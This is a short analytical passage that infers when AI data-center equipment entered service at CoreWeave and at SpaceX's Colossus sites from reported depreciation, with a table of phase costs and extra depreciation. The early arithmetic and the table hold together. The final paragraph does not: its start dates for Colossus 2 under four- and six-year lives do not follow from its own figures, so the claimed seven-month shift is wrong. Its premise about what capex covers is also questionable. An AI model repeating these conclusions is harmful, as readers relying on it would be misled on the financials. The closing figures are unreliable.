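CoreWeave is a simpler case because most of its assets are chips and other computing equipment. Its depreciation rose from $621 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $783 million in the fourth, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of CoreWeave, Inc. from 31 Dec 2023 to 31 Dec 2025*. With a six-year life, the $162 million increase represents $3.9 billion of equipment, which is half of what entered service in the third quarter plus half of what entered service in the fourth. CoreWeave's capex, which covers only assets in service, was $1.9 billion in the third quarter, so about $5.9 billion must have entered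 service in the fourth, three times as much. This suggests CoreWeave had started to clear its backlog of stored equipment before the end of 2025.

Depreciation at SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, can be checked against known opening dates. Its GPU depreciation rose by $1.673 billion in 2025. The table estimates how much of that increase should come from the Colossus sites, using Epoch AI's price of $26 million per megawatt for servers and network equipment and a five-year life.

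| Phase | Estimated cost | Extra months in service in 2025 compared with 2024 | Extra depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | $3.9 billion | 8 | $0.52 billion |
| Colossus 1, second phase | $3.9 billion | 11 | $0.72 billion |
| Colossus 2, first phase | $6.0 billion | 3 | $0.30 billion |
| Total | $13.8 billion | | $1.54 billion |

The total is within 10% of the reported increase, which supports both the dates and the cost estimates, but this comparison is much less useful for measuring a delay. To match the reported figure exactly, depreciation on the first phase of Colossus 2 would have to start around the beginning of December 2025 with a four-year life, in mid-August with a five-year life, or in early May with a six-year life. Changing the assumed life from four years to six therefore moves the estimated start about seven months earlier, and that shift is longer than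 the top of Epoch AI's range for the whole deployment lag.
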